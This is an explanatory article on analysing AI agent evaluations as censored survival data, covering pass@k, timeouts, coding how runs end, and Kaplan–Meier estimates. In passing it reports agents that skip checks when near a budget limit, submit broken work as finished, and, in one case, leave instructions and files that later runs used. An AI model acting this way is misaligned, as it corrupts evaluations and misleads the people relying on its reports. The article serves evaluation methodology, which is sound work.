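# Analysing AI agent evaluations as censored time-to-event data

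## Pass rates, runs that are cut off, and the basic ideas of survival analysis

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files or queries a database, reads the result and chooses its next action. Evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, and usually report a pass rate, the share of runs (attempts at a task) that succeed. Long runs cost money, so evaluators also set a budget in minutes, steps, dollars or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and stop any run that reaches it.

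Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. The event is often a death or the breakdown of a machine, hence the name, though the textbook chapter *Introduction to Survival Analysis* suggests "time-to-event models" as a better one. Much of the field deals with the gap in the data left when a study ends while some of its patients are still alive. An agent that is still working when its budget runs out leaves the same kind of gap.

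### From the first command to the score

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line, is a typical case. An agent here is a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a timed exam. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment with software and files in place), a known correct solution, a test, and limits on processors, memory and time. The test runs after the agent has stopped and checks the container's final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

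If an agent attempts a task n times and c of the runs pass, its success rate on that task is c/n. The pass rate is the average of these success rates over all tasks. When every task gets the same number of runs, the pass rate equals the share of all runs that pass within the budget.

This calculation gives a zero to two different kinds of run. In one, the agent submits an answer after ten minutes and the test rejects it. In the other, the agent is still working when its hour runs out. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents write programs that look for faults in code, follows the usual practice of not counting unfinished runs as successes when it varies the time budget. Both zeros correctly record that the agent did not pass within the hour. But the zero is much stronger evidence that the agent can't do the task when its answer was rejected, because a longer limit would not have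 changed that result. For the unfinished run, the evaluator knows only that the agent had not succeeded by the time limit.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), where agents build simulations of living tissue, only 4 of 225 runs with the model GPT-6.1 Sol reached the four-hour limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 19.3% of runs ran out of budget before they produced a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, timeouts made up more than half of the failed runs overall. Their share ranged from 18% under the Gemini CLI harness to 68% under Claude Code, though the harnesses did not all run the same models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer tasks, reports that 518 of 660 unresolved runs ended because the 90-minute budget expired while the agent was still working. A low pass rate on that benchmark could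 mean that the agents can't do the tasks, or just that they are too slow to finish within the budget.

Buchanan and colleagues tested this directly by extending the time limits, up to 32 times the original. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points lower with the harness Terminus-2 than with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The longer limit closed that gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini it shrank a gap of 30 points to 5. So much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. However, most timed-out runs were still far from finished in the tasks that Li and colleagues used. These tasks give partial credit between 0 and 1, and the average credit of timed-out runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models.

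A timeout does not always mean a failure, either. Terminal-Bench grades the work an agent has left when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs it grades pass. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, marks a run that exceeds its budget as a timeout even if a submission file exists. The same behaviour can therefore pass under one protocol and count as a timeout under another.

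### What a stopped run leaves on record

Survival analysis handles the unfinished run by recording exactly what the evaluator knows about it. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, give the set-up for agents. After every step a checker, for example a unit test, looks at the run so far and returns 1 if the agent has done the task and 0 if it has not. The event time $T$ is the first step at which the checker returns 1. If that never happens, $T = \infty$. The censoring time $C$ is the step at which the evaluator will stop the run if success has not come by then. Whichever comes first ends the run, so the record consists of a time and an event indicator:

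$$\tilde{T} = \min(T, C), \qquad \Delta = 1 \text{ if } T \le C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With a budget of 50 steps, a run that succeeds at step 31 gives the record (31, 1). A run still going after step 50 gives (50, 0), which means that $T$ is greater than 50 and could be infinite. Statisticians call this run right-censored. A run that succeeds at step 50 gives (50, 1), so the indicator is needed to tell it apart from a censored run.

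A wrong final answer is harder to fit into this scheme. If the agent submits at step 20 and the test rejects the work, recording the run as (20, 0) would imply that it could still have succeeded at step 21, when the submission had ruled that out. A wrong submission is a competing event, meaning an event after which the event of interest can no longer happen. An analysis that treats it as censoring will usually overestimate the agent's chance of success.

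### The survival function and the hazard

The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$:

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t).$$

With success as the event, $S(t)$ is the chance that a run has not succeeded after $t$ steps, and $1 - S(t)$ is the chance that it succeeds within $t$ steps. A pass rate at a budget of 50 steps measures $1 - S(50)$, which is one point on a curve. The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard tool for estimating the whole curve from partly censored records.

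The hazard concerns only the runs that have not had the event yet. When time comes in steps, it is the probability that the event happens at step $t$, given that it has not happened earlier:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

To be without success after step 3, a run must get past steps 1, 2 and 3 without one. The chance of that is the product of the three chances of getting past, so in general

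$$S(t) = \prod_{j \le t} \bigl(1 - h(j)\bigr).$$

Here is a made-up agent with hazards of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50 at its first three steps.

| Step | Hazard of success | Chance of succeeding at exactly this step | S(t) | Sum of hazards so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Out of 100 runs, an average of 20 would succeed at step 1 and another 20 at step 2. The hazard is higher at step 2 because those 20 successes come from the 80 runs that had not yet succeeded. At step 3, half of the remaining 60 would succeed, leaving 30 without a success.

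In continuous time the hazard becomes a rate. Write $f(t)$ for the probability density of $T$. Then

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)} = -\frac{d}{dt}\log S(t), \qquad \Lambda(t) = \int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du, \qquad S(t) = e^{-\Lambda(t)}.$$

$\Lambda(t)$ is the cumulative hazard, the total hazard a run has accumulated by time $t$. Any one of the three functions determines the other two. The last column of the table gives the cumulative hazard for discrete steps, where the exponential formula is only approximate. In the table, $e^{-0.95}$ is about 0.39, while the true $S(3)$ is 0.30. The approximation is close when steps are short and each has a small hazard $h$, because $1 - h$ is then close to $e^{-h}$.

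"Hazard" is an odd word for the chance that something goes well. *Introduction to Survival Analysis* notes that many writers prefer "event incidence rate" for desirable events, with the same mathematics. When the event is death, $S(t)$ eventually falls to zero because all patients die, but an agent may be unable to do a task at any budget. In that case $T$ is infinite, $S(t)$ levels off above zero and the cumulative hazard stops growing. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits, the curves for some small open models flattened in this way, with tasks still unsolved.

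### When being stopped says nothing about the event

These methods would be of little use if stopped runs differed from the others in some hidden way. Suppose a patient leaves a clinical trial after two years. If the patient moved to another city for a job, the statistician can reasonably assume that their prospects match those of similar patients who stayed. If the patient left because they were too ill to travel, that assumption makes the treatment look better than it is. Machine tests are simpler. A laboratory decides beforehand to run a batch of pumps for 1,000 hours, and any pump still running at the end stops because the test is over, regardless of its condition.

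Independent censoring is the assumption that, given what is known about a run, the fact that it was stopped gives no information about when its event would have come. The pump example satisfies this assumption, but the sick patient example violates it. Maor Lotan and colleagues write the assumption as a conditional independence of $C$ and $T$, given the information available about the task, how long the user has already let the agent run, and the history of earlier tasks. In their example, employees at a company use an agent and sometimes stop it before it has finished. If an employee stops a run because the work looks hopeless, the run is censored *because* $T$ is large, and the assumption fails as it does for the patient. Lotan and colleagues propose continuing some of the runs, chosen at random, in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the environment).

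Computer scientists faced this problem well before agents existed. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, or prove that there is none, and their running times vary enormously. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, found formulas that took one solver more than ten days. They gave each run a cut-off of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time, 12 hours on average. Because the cut-off was drawn at random, it could not depend on how close the solver was to finishing, which makes this a nearly ideal example of independent censoring.

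An ordinary benchmark budget is closer to the pump example, since the evaluator fixes it in advance. But the condition "given what is known about a run" still matters, because time limits can differ between tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the contributor of each task chose its time limit. If contributors gave hard tasks more time, then in a pool of all runs a short cut-off would be a sign of an easy task, and $C$ and $T$ would be positively correlated. Within a single task, every run has the same limit, so this correlation disappears. No assumption about independence can provide information about what happens after the longest budget tried.

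### Two clocks

Papers on agents apply this vocabulary to two different clocks, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

The first clock measures steps, tokens or minutes within a single run. The event is usually success, as in everything above, so an $S(t)$ that drops quickly is good. The event can also be a failure, in which case a high $S(t)$ is good. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) times the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats this as the failure. An agent that makes no such claim in all 20 steps is right-censored at step 20.

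The other clock is the time a human would need for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used it to reanalyse results from METR, an organisation that studies the length of tasks that agents can complete. The event is now failure, and $S(t)$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human $t$ minutes. Ord proposed that the hazard is constant, meaning that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, so $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The task length with a 50% success rate, which METR calls the time horizon, is then the agent's half-life.

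A run at a one-hour task records only whether the agent succeeded, so the failure time is not observed. This notional time, in human-minutes, is above 60 if the run succeeds and below 60 if it fails. The agent's own working time is a separate quantity and could be four minutes or four hours. Reading the curve as an account of what happens *during* a task requires the further assumption that short tasks can stand in for the opening parts of long ones. For example, the first hour of a two-hour task must carry the same risk of failure as a complete one-hour task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption. These data cannot test it because no task appears at two lengths.

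The confusion matters in practice when someone reports that an agent's hazard falls over time. If the clock is the agent's own working time and the event is success, this is bad news, because the longer a run has gone without success, the less likely it is to succeed in the next minute. The evaluator might as well stop early. If the clock is human time and the event is failure, a falling hazard is good news, because each further minute of task length adds less risk than the one before.

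### Attempts as a clock

Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so evaluators often run each task several times and commonly summarise the results in one of two ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, for computer programs. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. Pass@k suits work where a good test can pick out a correct solution from several attempts, while pass^k suits an agent that has to serve every customer properly. For a single task with success probability $p$ and independent runs, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. If each run has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

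In practice $p$ is unknown. The evaluator makes $n$ runs of a task, counts $c$ successes, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and then averages each over tasks. The formulas go through every way of choosing k of the n runs, and give the share of choices with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. With two successes in four runs, five of the six possible pairs contain a success and one pair contains two, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Putting $c/n$ into $1 - (1-p)^k$ instead gives 3/4, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Either way the runs have to be interchangeable, which, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, requires that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

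Now let $T$ be the number of the first successful attempt. The probability that the first k attempts all fail is $\Pr(T > k)$, which equals 1 − pass@k, so 1 − pass@k is a survival function with time measured in attempts. Pass^k is also a survival function, with the first failure as the event.

When time is counted in attempts, the hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. For one task with independent runs, it is constant at $p$, but the average over a benchmark can fall from one attempt to the next. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tool use, the model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.79% of runs and had a pass@3 of 87.62%. The hazard at the first attempt is about 74%. Kimi-K3 solves a little over half of the remaining 26% of cases in the next two attempts, which is a hazard of roughly 31% per attempt. This fall does not necessarily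 mean that Kimi-K3 gets worse as it tries again, because easy tasks tend to be solved on the first attempt, leaving the hard ones.

A pass rate at a fixed budget records only one point on a curve. It omits how long each run took and whether a failed run ended in a rejected answer or was interrupted. The question is whether keeping this information and treating interrupted runs as censored gives a better estimate of what an agent can do, and whether the assumptions this requires hold for real benchmarks.

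## Choosing what to time and classifying how each run ended

Suppose an agent attempts one task 100 times, with a one-hour limit on each run. Forty runs pass, 25 submit work that fails the test, and 35 are still going when the hour is up. How to count those 35 depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

If the quantity of interest is how often the agent solves the task within an hour, the answer is 40%. This quantity is $\Pr(T \le B)$, where $T$ is the time of the first success and $B$ is the budget. Whether $T \le B$ is known for every run, so the 35 runs that timed out count as failures and nothing is censored at $B$.

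But the evaluator might want to know how often the agent would solve the task given longer. This is $\Pr(T \le B')$ for some larger budget $B'$, and now the 35 runs are censored at 60 minutes. The answer could be anything from 40%, if none would have succeeded, to 75%, if all would have. Throwing the 35 runs out gives 40/65, or 62%, which is not a valid answer to either question.

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate, and many disputes about timeouts are disputes about the estimand. For example, two harnesses running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench differed by 20 points, but the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time. Someone who needs the work by the original deadline should still treat that gap as real, while someone who wants to know what GPT-5.4 can do should not. They could disagree about the score even if they agreed about what happened in every run.

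Some benchmarks grade whatever exists when time runs out, so they have a different estimand, the quality of the work after at most $B$. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops runs after five hours and scores the files they have left. The 3.8% of runs that reached this cap scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, against 33.2 for the rest. Giving the capped runs zero would lower the overall average by only about 0.8 points, but the choice matters a lot where timeouts are common.

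"Given longer" could mean resuming the stopped run or starting a new run with a bigger budget. These are equivalent only if the agent doesn't know its budget, because an agent that knows it has two steps left may skip its checks and submit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that estimates at the tested budget are valid whether or not the agent knows its limit, but don't carry over to another budget if it does. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations in Bouke's audit, 90 do not state whether the agent knew its budget.

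In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) tested how often timed-out runs would have succeeded if allowed to continue. They resumed 100 runs that had hit a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and continued each one up to ten times. In the 87 cases with enough usable continuations, the average success rate was 24%. About two thirds of the runs never succeeded in any continuation, while 23% succeeded more than half the time. Counting every timed-out run as a failure would therefore be roughly right for most of them but badly wrong for a sizeable minority. Even the runs that never succeeded may have had some chance of success, because each had only about nine continuations, and a run with a 28% chance of success would fail all nine about 5% of the time.

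An agent can also make a mistake it is unlikely to recover from long before the run ends. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an agent repairing a bug in the plotting library matplotlib. When restarted from step 5, the agent solved the task in 9 of 32 tries. At step 6 it turned to the wrong part of the code, and when restarted from there it solved the task in 0 of 32. The original run continued to at least step 49, and a longer budget probably would not have helped.

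### Minutes, tokens, steps and dollars

The evaluator also has to choose a clock. Wall-clock time measures how long a user waits, but it includes delays unrelated to the agent, such as a queue at a busy model provider. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai.util*, a manual page for the evaluation framework Inspect, therefore defines "working time" as wall-clock time minus known waiting. Working time can come out too low, because the clock stops for the whole agent when one part waits while another works. For some model providers it still includes retries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*. The example in that guide sets limits of 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of wall-clock time. A run that reaches the wall-clock limit first has probably spent most of its time waiting, and it should be distinguished in the log from a run that used up its working time.

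Token counts don't depend on server speed, but models split text into tokens differently, and studies differ in which tokens they count. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) counts the prompt at every step as well as the output, so if an agent rereads its whole history at each step, the same text is counted many times. Hidden reasoning also complicates token counts. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) capped each response at 1,024 tokens and report that providers differ in which tokens they count towards such a cap. Where reasoning counts, a model can reach the cap before doing anything.

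Steps are easy to count but hard to compare across agents, because one agent's step may be a short command while another's is a script that does the work of twenty such commands. The repair agents in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* also have different caps, with 40 iterations for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. Bouke found 17 different units of attempt across the audited evaluations, and hazards in different units, such as per tool call and per minute, are not directly comparable.

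Measuring run length in dollars puts different resources on one scale, and money is often what the evaluator is short of. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard figures in which one pass over GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, cost $1,305 with Claude 5 and $122 with GPT-5.5 under the same harness. But a price cut would change the measured length of every run even if the agent behaved the same. An evaluator who logs token counts by type can recompute the cost later.

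The safest clock for the analysis is the one on which the evaluator set the budget, even if another seems more interesting. If every run has a limit of 60 minutes but the analysis counts steps, a run with slow steps may be cut off at step 20 and a run with quick steps at step 200. Steps may tend to be slow when an attempt is going badly, for example because of long computations or repeated command timeouts. Being cut off at an early step is then a sign of a bad run, which makes the censoring informative rather than independent. Measuring time in minutes avoids this problem because every run has the same limit.

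### The moment of success

Terminal-Bench, like many other benchmarks, tests only the final state, so the recorded time of success is when the agent finished, which may be much later than when it first had a correct solution. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. The agent made the one correct edit at step 23 and kept testing until step 45. An analysis based on the end of the run would put the event at step 45.

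Agents can also lose a correct solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a Gemini 3 Flash run that reached the solution, then edited it out and never got it back. A Gemini 3.1 Pro run in the same study had code that would have passed the hidden tests, but kept working to repair a second, unrelated bug. Both runs count as successes if the event is "first reaches a correct state", but the Gemini 3 Flash run counts as a failure if the event is "hands in correct work".

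An evaluator can reasonably time either the first correct state or the submission. The first correct state is the right choice if a user would have a reliable test and could stop the agent as soon as its work passed. Otherwise the user has to rely on the agent to stop when it has finished, so the time of submission is better. To measure the time to the first correct state, the evaluator can save a copy of the environment after each step and run the tests on the copies later, out of the agent's sight. This takes storage and computing time, but the agent doesn't have to run again.

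A run may be graded too early. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) notes that a tool call may still be running when the agent stops. A success or failure is final only if nothing still running can change the result.

### How to code each ending

The table below shows the coding under both estimands, with success as the event. A competing event is one after which success can no longer happen.

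| How the run ended | "Solves it within budget B" | "Would solve it given longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success at the recorded time | Success at the recorded time |
| Wrong submission | Failure | Competing event |
| Giving up | Failure | Competing event with its own label |
| Budget reached, work fails the test | Failure | Censored at B |
| Budget reached, work passes the test | Success by B, exact time unknown | Success by B, exact time unknown |
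| Infrastructure crash before B, external cause | Censored at the crash | Censored at the crash |
| Crash that the agent caused | Failure | Competing event |
| Unparseable output that ends the run | Failure | Competing event |
| Stop because the run looked hopeless | Outcome unknown, informative censoring | Outcome unknown, informative censoring |

If the event is a failure, as in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the codes for how runs ended change, and a censored run, in which no failure was observed, is the best result an agent can get.

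When a run can end in either success or a wrong submission, estimating the chance of success requires an estimator for competing events. If the harness lets the agent try again after a rejected submission, only the last submission ends the run.

Giving up is similar, but it deserves its own label because an agent that admits it failed causes less trouble than one that submits broken work as finished. Most of the evaluations in Bouke's audit can't make this distinction. Of the 102, 58 do not code safe stopping, where the agent reports that it can't do the task or hands over to a human, and only 26 treat it as a full outcome. The harness must also give the agent a working way to stop. Bouke cites an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task with a command that didn't work, and then attempted to give up seven more times. If the log didn't record such attempts, the run would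 look like one that kept working until the budget ran out. An agent that gives up at step 49 because it knows the limit is 50 might well have continued with a limit of 100, so its run is closer to a timeout.

Timeouts can be hard to recognise after the fact. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers tasks adapted from many benchmarks, labels a run a timeout if an error message mentions one, if the running time came within about 5% of the limit, or if the last message breaks off before an announced action. The running-time rule will mislabel a run in which the agent submits a wrong answer just before the limit. It would be better for the harness to record which limit ended the run.

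*ToolBottleneckBench* does record this. Xu and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and set-up on synthetic office tasks, with limits on tokens per response, tokens per run, tool calls and turns. Of 20,408 exactly graded runs, 3,725 failed. Half of the failures had exceeded the run's token budget or the call limit, and 28.7% broke off at the cap on a single response. In another 12.8%, the harness stopped the agent because it could no longer finish within its remaining calls. Harness limits therefore ended 91.5% of the failed runs, and only 5.5% reached a wrong conclusion.

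These limits were tight. The call limit, for instance, was the smallest possible number of calls plus two, so the 91.5% shouldn't be read as typical of other benchmarks. The figure also doesn't mean that 91.5% of the failures would have been successes with looser limits. Xu and colleagues tested this for the cap on responses. In the six combinations that hit the cap most, showing the model 128 tools instead of 8 lowered success by 43.7 points, but by only 2.7 points when the cap was sixteen times as large. For those agents, most of the failures were due to the cap. The effect of allowing more calls or a larger total budget is unknown because those limits stayed fixed.

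The grader in the same benchmark also labels each failure with the first requirement the run did not meet. It put 849 failures under "selection", meaning the choice of tools. None of these runs had called a tool, and the response cap had cut off 838 of them. Without a record of which runs hit the cap, an evaluator would conclude that the models were bad at choosing tools.

### Which stops are independent

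Treating a stopped run as censored is safe only under assumptions, and Raghu and colleagues write down two. Let $T^*$ be the step at which the outcome would have become settled, as a success or a failure, $C$ the step at which the harness would stop the run, and $X$ the task. Let $Y$ be the eventual outcome, $Z = \min(T^*, C)$ the step at which observation ends, $\Delta$ the indicator that the outcome was seen, and $\mathcal{H}_Z$ everything that happened up to that point. Then

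$$\text{non-informative censoring:}\quad T^* \perp C \mid X, \qquad\qquad \text{administrative stop:}\quad Y \perp (C, \Delta) \mid \mathcal{H}_Z.$$

Non-informative censoring is independent censoring within a single task. A stop is administrative if someone who has seen the whole run so far learns nothing more about whether the run would have succeeded from where the limit fell. A 30-step limit fixed beforehand meets both definitions.

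A limit of 30 steps stops any run still going at step 30, however promising it is. The assumptions concern this limit, so timeouts are not informative just because they happen mostly on hard tasks. A timeout does show that the run was slow, but recording that nothing had been settled by step 30 already captures this.

Raghu and colleagues treat runs that reach the step limit as censored, but not runs that end in unparseable output. They ran the model Gemma 4 31B 500 times on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of these runs, 163 ended with a score, 145 reached the limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the model wrote something that the harness could not read as an action. They argue that the agent produced the malformed output itself, and that such errors plausibly go together with difficult tasks and a low chance of success. Censoring these 192 runs would mean assuming that, had they continued,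 they would have done as well as the others.

This is convincing. Raghu and colleagues then leave out the 192 runs, which suits their purpose of scoring an agent's forecasts of its own success. An estimate of how often the agent succeeds should instead count these runs as failures. Leaving them out would divide the same number of successes by 308 runs instead of 500, which makes the rate 1.6 times as high, so the agent's own formatting errors would raise its measured success rate.

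There are two exceptions. Some harnesses let the agent retry after a malformed step, in which case the run hasn't ended. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a simulated marshmallow test, excludes invalid steps under rules fixed in advance. The software may also be at fault. Xu and colleagues mention a program between the model and the harness that silently drops well-formed tool calls, which is an infrastructure failure that can be detected only in the raw output.

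### Crashes

If a provider's servers go down at minute 20, the run is censored at minute 20 because the crash has nothing to do with the agent. This holds even when the evaluation measures success within an hour, because the run was cut off before the hour was up. An evaluator can also repeat the run, provided that the rule for repeating does not depend on how the run was going.

Many crashes depend partly on what the agent does. An agent that loads a huge file can run out of memory, while a more careful agent on the same machine would not. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest allowance. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented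 spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks that they could not solve before. Crashes therefore can't be cleanly separated from failures to do the task within the resources available. Crashes also affect some harnesses more than others. The company Z.ai found that a missing software package in Terminal-Bench 2.0 crashed Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues report that repairs of this kind alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

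Evaluators treat infrastructure failures differently. Xu and colleagues counted their 9 as failures of the agent, which is harmless with so few. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI reported results for o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because of infrastructure trouble.

When Buchanan and colleagues broke down how Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs ended, they kept only passes, completed wrong answers and agent timeouts. This excluded about 27% of all runs, including sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions by the provider. The 11.8% pass rate of timed-out runs therefore describes only the runs that remained. Among these, timeouts outnumber wrong answers most clearly for weaker pairings of agent and model, such as Terminus-2 with Qwen 3.5 9B.

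Ignoring the 27% is probably safe if all of these runs broke down before the agent had done anything. Without that knowledge, the range of possible pass rates is wide. If an agent passes 60% of the runs that remain after 27% are removed, its pass rate over all runs could be anywhere from 44%, if every removed run would have failed, to 71%, if every one would have passed. The true rate is surely less extreme, but leading agents often differ by only a few points.

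### Runs stopped because they looked hopeless

Evaluators can save money by ending runs whose outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues' *EarlyEval* system does this with two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, trained on earlier runs by other agents. The classifiers use signals such as repeated actions, error messages and test results at each step, and the system halts the run when either classifier's confidence is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, it halted about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of the steps. It records the predicted outcome as the score, which shifted each agent's pass rate by 1.1 points on average.

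Stopping runs once their outcome seems predictable is a reasonable trade-off when estimating a pass rate, but it can bias a survival curve. An analyst who codes predicted failures as censored will overestimate success, as happens when an employee interrupts runs that look hopeless. Coding near-certain successes as censored will underestimate it. Raghu and colleagues identify this kind of stopping as a violation of their assumptions. Using the predictions as outcomes avoids most of this bias, but some predictions are wrong, and they don't include the time of success. Letting a random share of the halted runs continue, as Maor Lotan and colleagues propose for runs that users interrupt, would supply the missing times.

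The infeasibility stops in *ToolBottleneckBench*, though similar, happen only when the agent cannot succeed within the call limit, such as when it needs four more calls and has three left. The run is therefore a failure if the estimand is success within the limit. But the stop is informative censoring if we want to estimate what the agent would do with more calls, because the agents stopped this way are those that have wasted calls.

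### What the log must hold

Most published evaluations don't record enough information to do any of this. In Bouke's audit, 79 of the 102 evaluations either don't separate running out of budget from failing or don't mention the distinction. Adding the partial and unclear cases raises the count to 90. These counts are uncertain because two readers agreed on questions of this kind only about three quarters of the time. Software is not the main obstacle, since tools such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect already have separate limits for messages, tokens, turns, clock time, working time and cost. Inspect also lets users choose whether an error fails the run, triggers a retry or goes to scoring.

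Bouke proposes a record with one row per attempt. Adapted to the timing of success, a log needs the following:

- The task, model, harness and their versions, and a label for any runs that shared an environment. According to *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that one agent had left instructions and files which later runs discovered and used.
- Every limit in force, its unit, and whether the agent knew about it.
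- For each step, the clock time, the waiting time, and the input, output and reasoning tokens.
- The ending, as one of the rows in the table above, together with the limit or error that caused it and the last raw output.
- Any attempt by the agent to stop, and whether the harness carried it out.
- The test result and the time of grading, plus results for intermediate states if the evaluator can afford them.
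- For runs that a monitor stopped, its rule, its score at each step, and whether the run was one of those chosen at random to continue.
- All runs that crashed, never started or had to be repeated, with the cause and the time of the crash.

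## Estimating the chance of success at every budget

Once an evaluator has a time and an ending for every run, they can estimate the chance of success at any budget up to the longest one tried. The standard method comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). Their examples were patients who lose contact with a study and vacuum tubes that break during a test, but a good agent log also contains everything the method needs.

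Suppose an agent makes ten runs at one task. Five have a limit of 30 minutes. Two of these succeed, at minutes 10 and 20, and the evaluator stops the other three at the limit. The other five runs have a limit of 60 minutes. Four succeed, at minutes 15, 25, 40 and 50, and one is still going at 60 minutes. The agent never submits a wrong answer.

Six of the ten runs pass, so the pooled pass rate is 60%. This rate mixes runs with 30-minute and 60-minute budgets, so it doesn't estimate the chance of success within either time. Every run had at least 30 minutes, and four of the ten succeeded in that time, so the estimated chance of success within 30 minutes is 40%.

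The chance of success within 60 minutes is harder to estimate because we don't know whether the three runs stopped at minute 30 would have succeeded. Counting them as failures gives 60% again. Leaving them out gives six successes in seven runs, or 86%, which is too high because it keeps the runs that succeeded under the 30-minute limit and drops those that hadn't. Kaplan and Meier show how large the error from leaving out such cases can be, using an imaginary test of 1,100 items, 100 tested for two years and 1,000 for one. Ignoring the 250 items that were still working when their one-year test ended makes it appear that only 1.8% of items last two years, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 12.7%.

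### Multiplying the shares that get past

An evaluator can estimate the chance that a run gets through each half hour without succeeding, then multiply the two estimates. All ten runs count towards the first half hour, and six of them had not succeeded by the end of it. Only three runs continued into the second half hour, and one of those had still not succeeded when it ended. The estimate of $S(60)$ is therefore $6/10 \times 1/3 = 0.2$, so the estimated chance of success within an hour is 80%.

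The Kaplan–Meier estimator does this at every moment when a success occurs. Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the times of the successes, $d_j$ the number of successes at $t_j$, and $r_j$ the number of runs at risk, meaning those still going just before $t_j$. Then

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{r_j}\right).$$

This is the product formula for $S(t)$ in discrete time, with the observed share $d_j/r_j$ in place of the hazard.

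| Minute | Runs at risk | What happens | Share that get past | Estimate of S(t) | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 success | 9/10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 15 | 9 | 1 success | 8/9 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 success | 7/8 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 25 | 7 | 1 success | 6/7 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 30 | 6 | 3 runs stopped | 1 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 success | 2/3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 success | 1/2 | 0.20 | 80% |
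| 60 | 1 | 1 run stopped | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |

If one run succeeds at the same time as another is stopped, by convention we treat the success as coming first, so the stopped run still counts as at risk.

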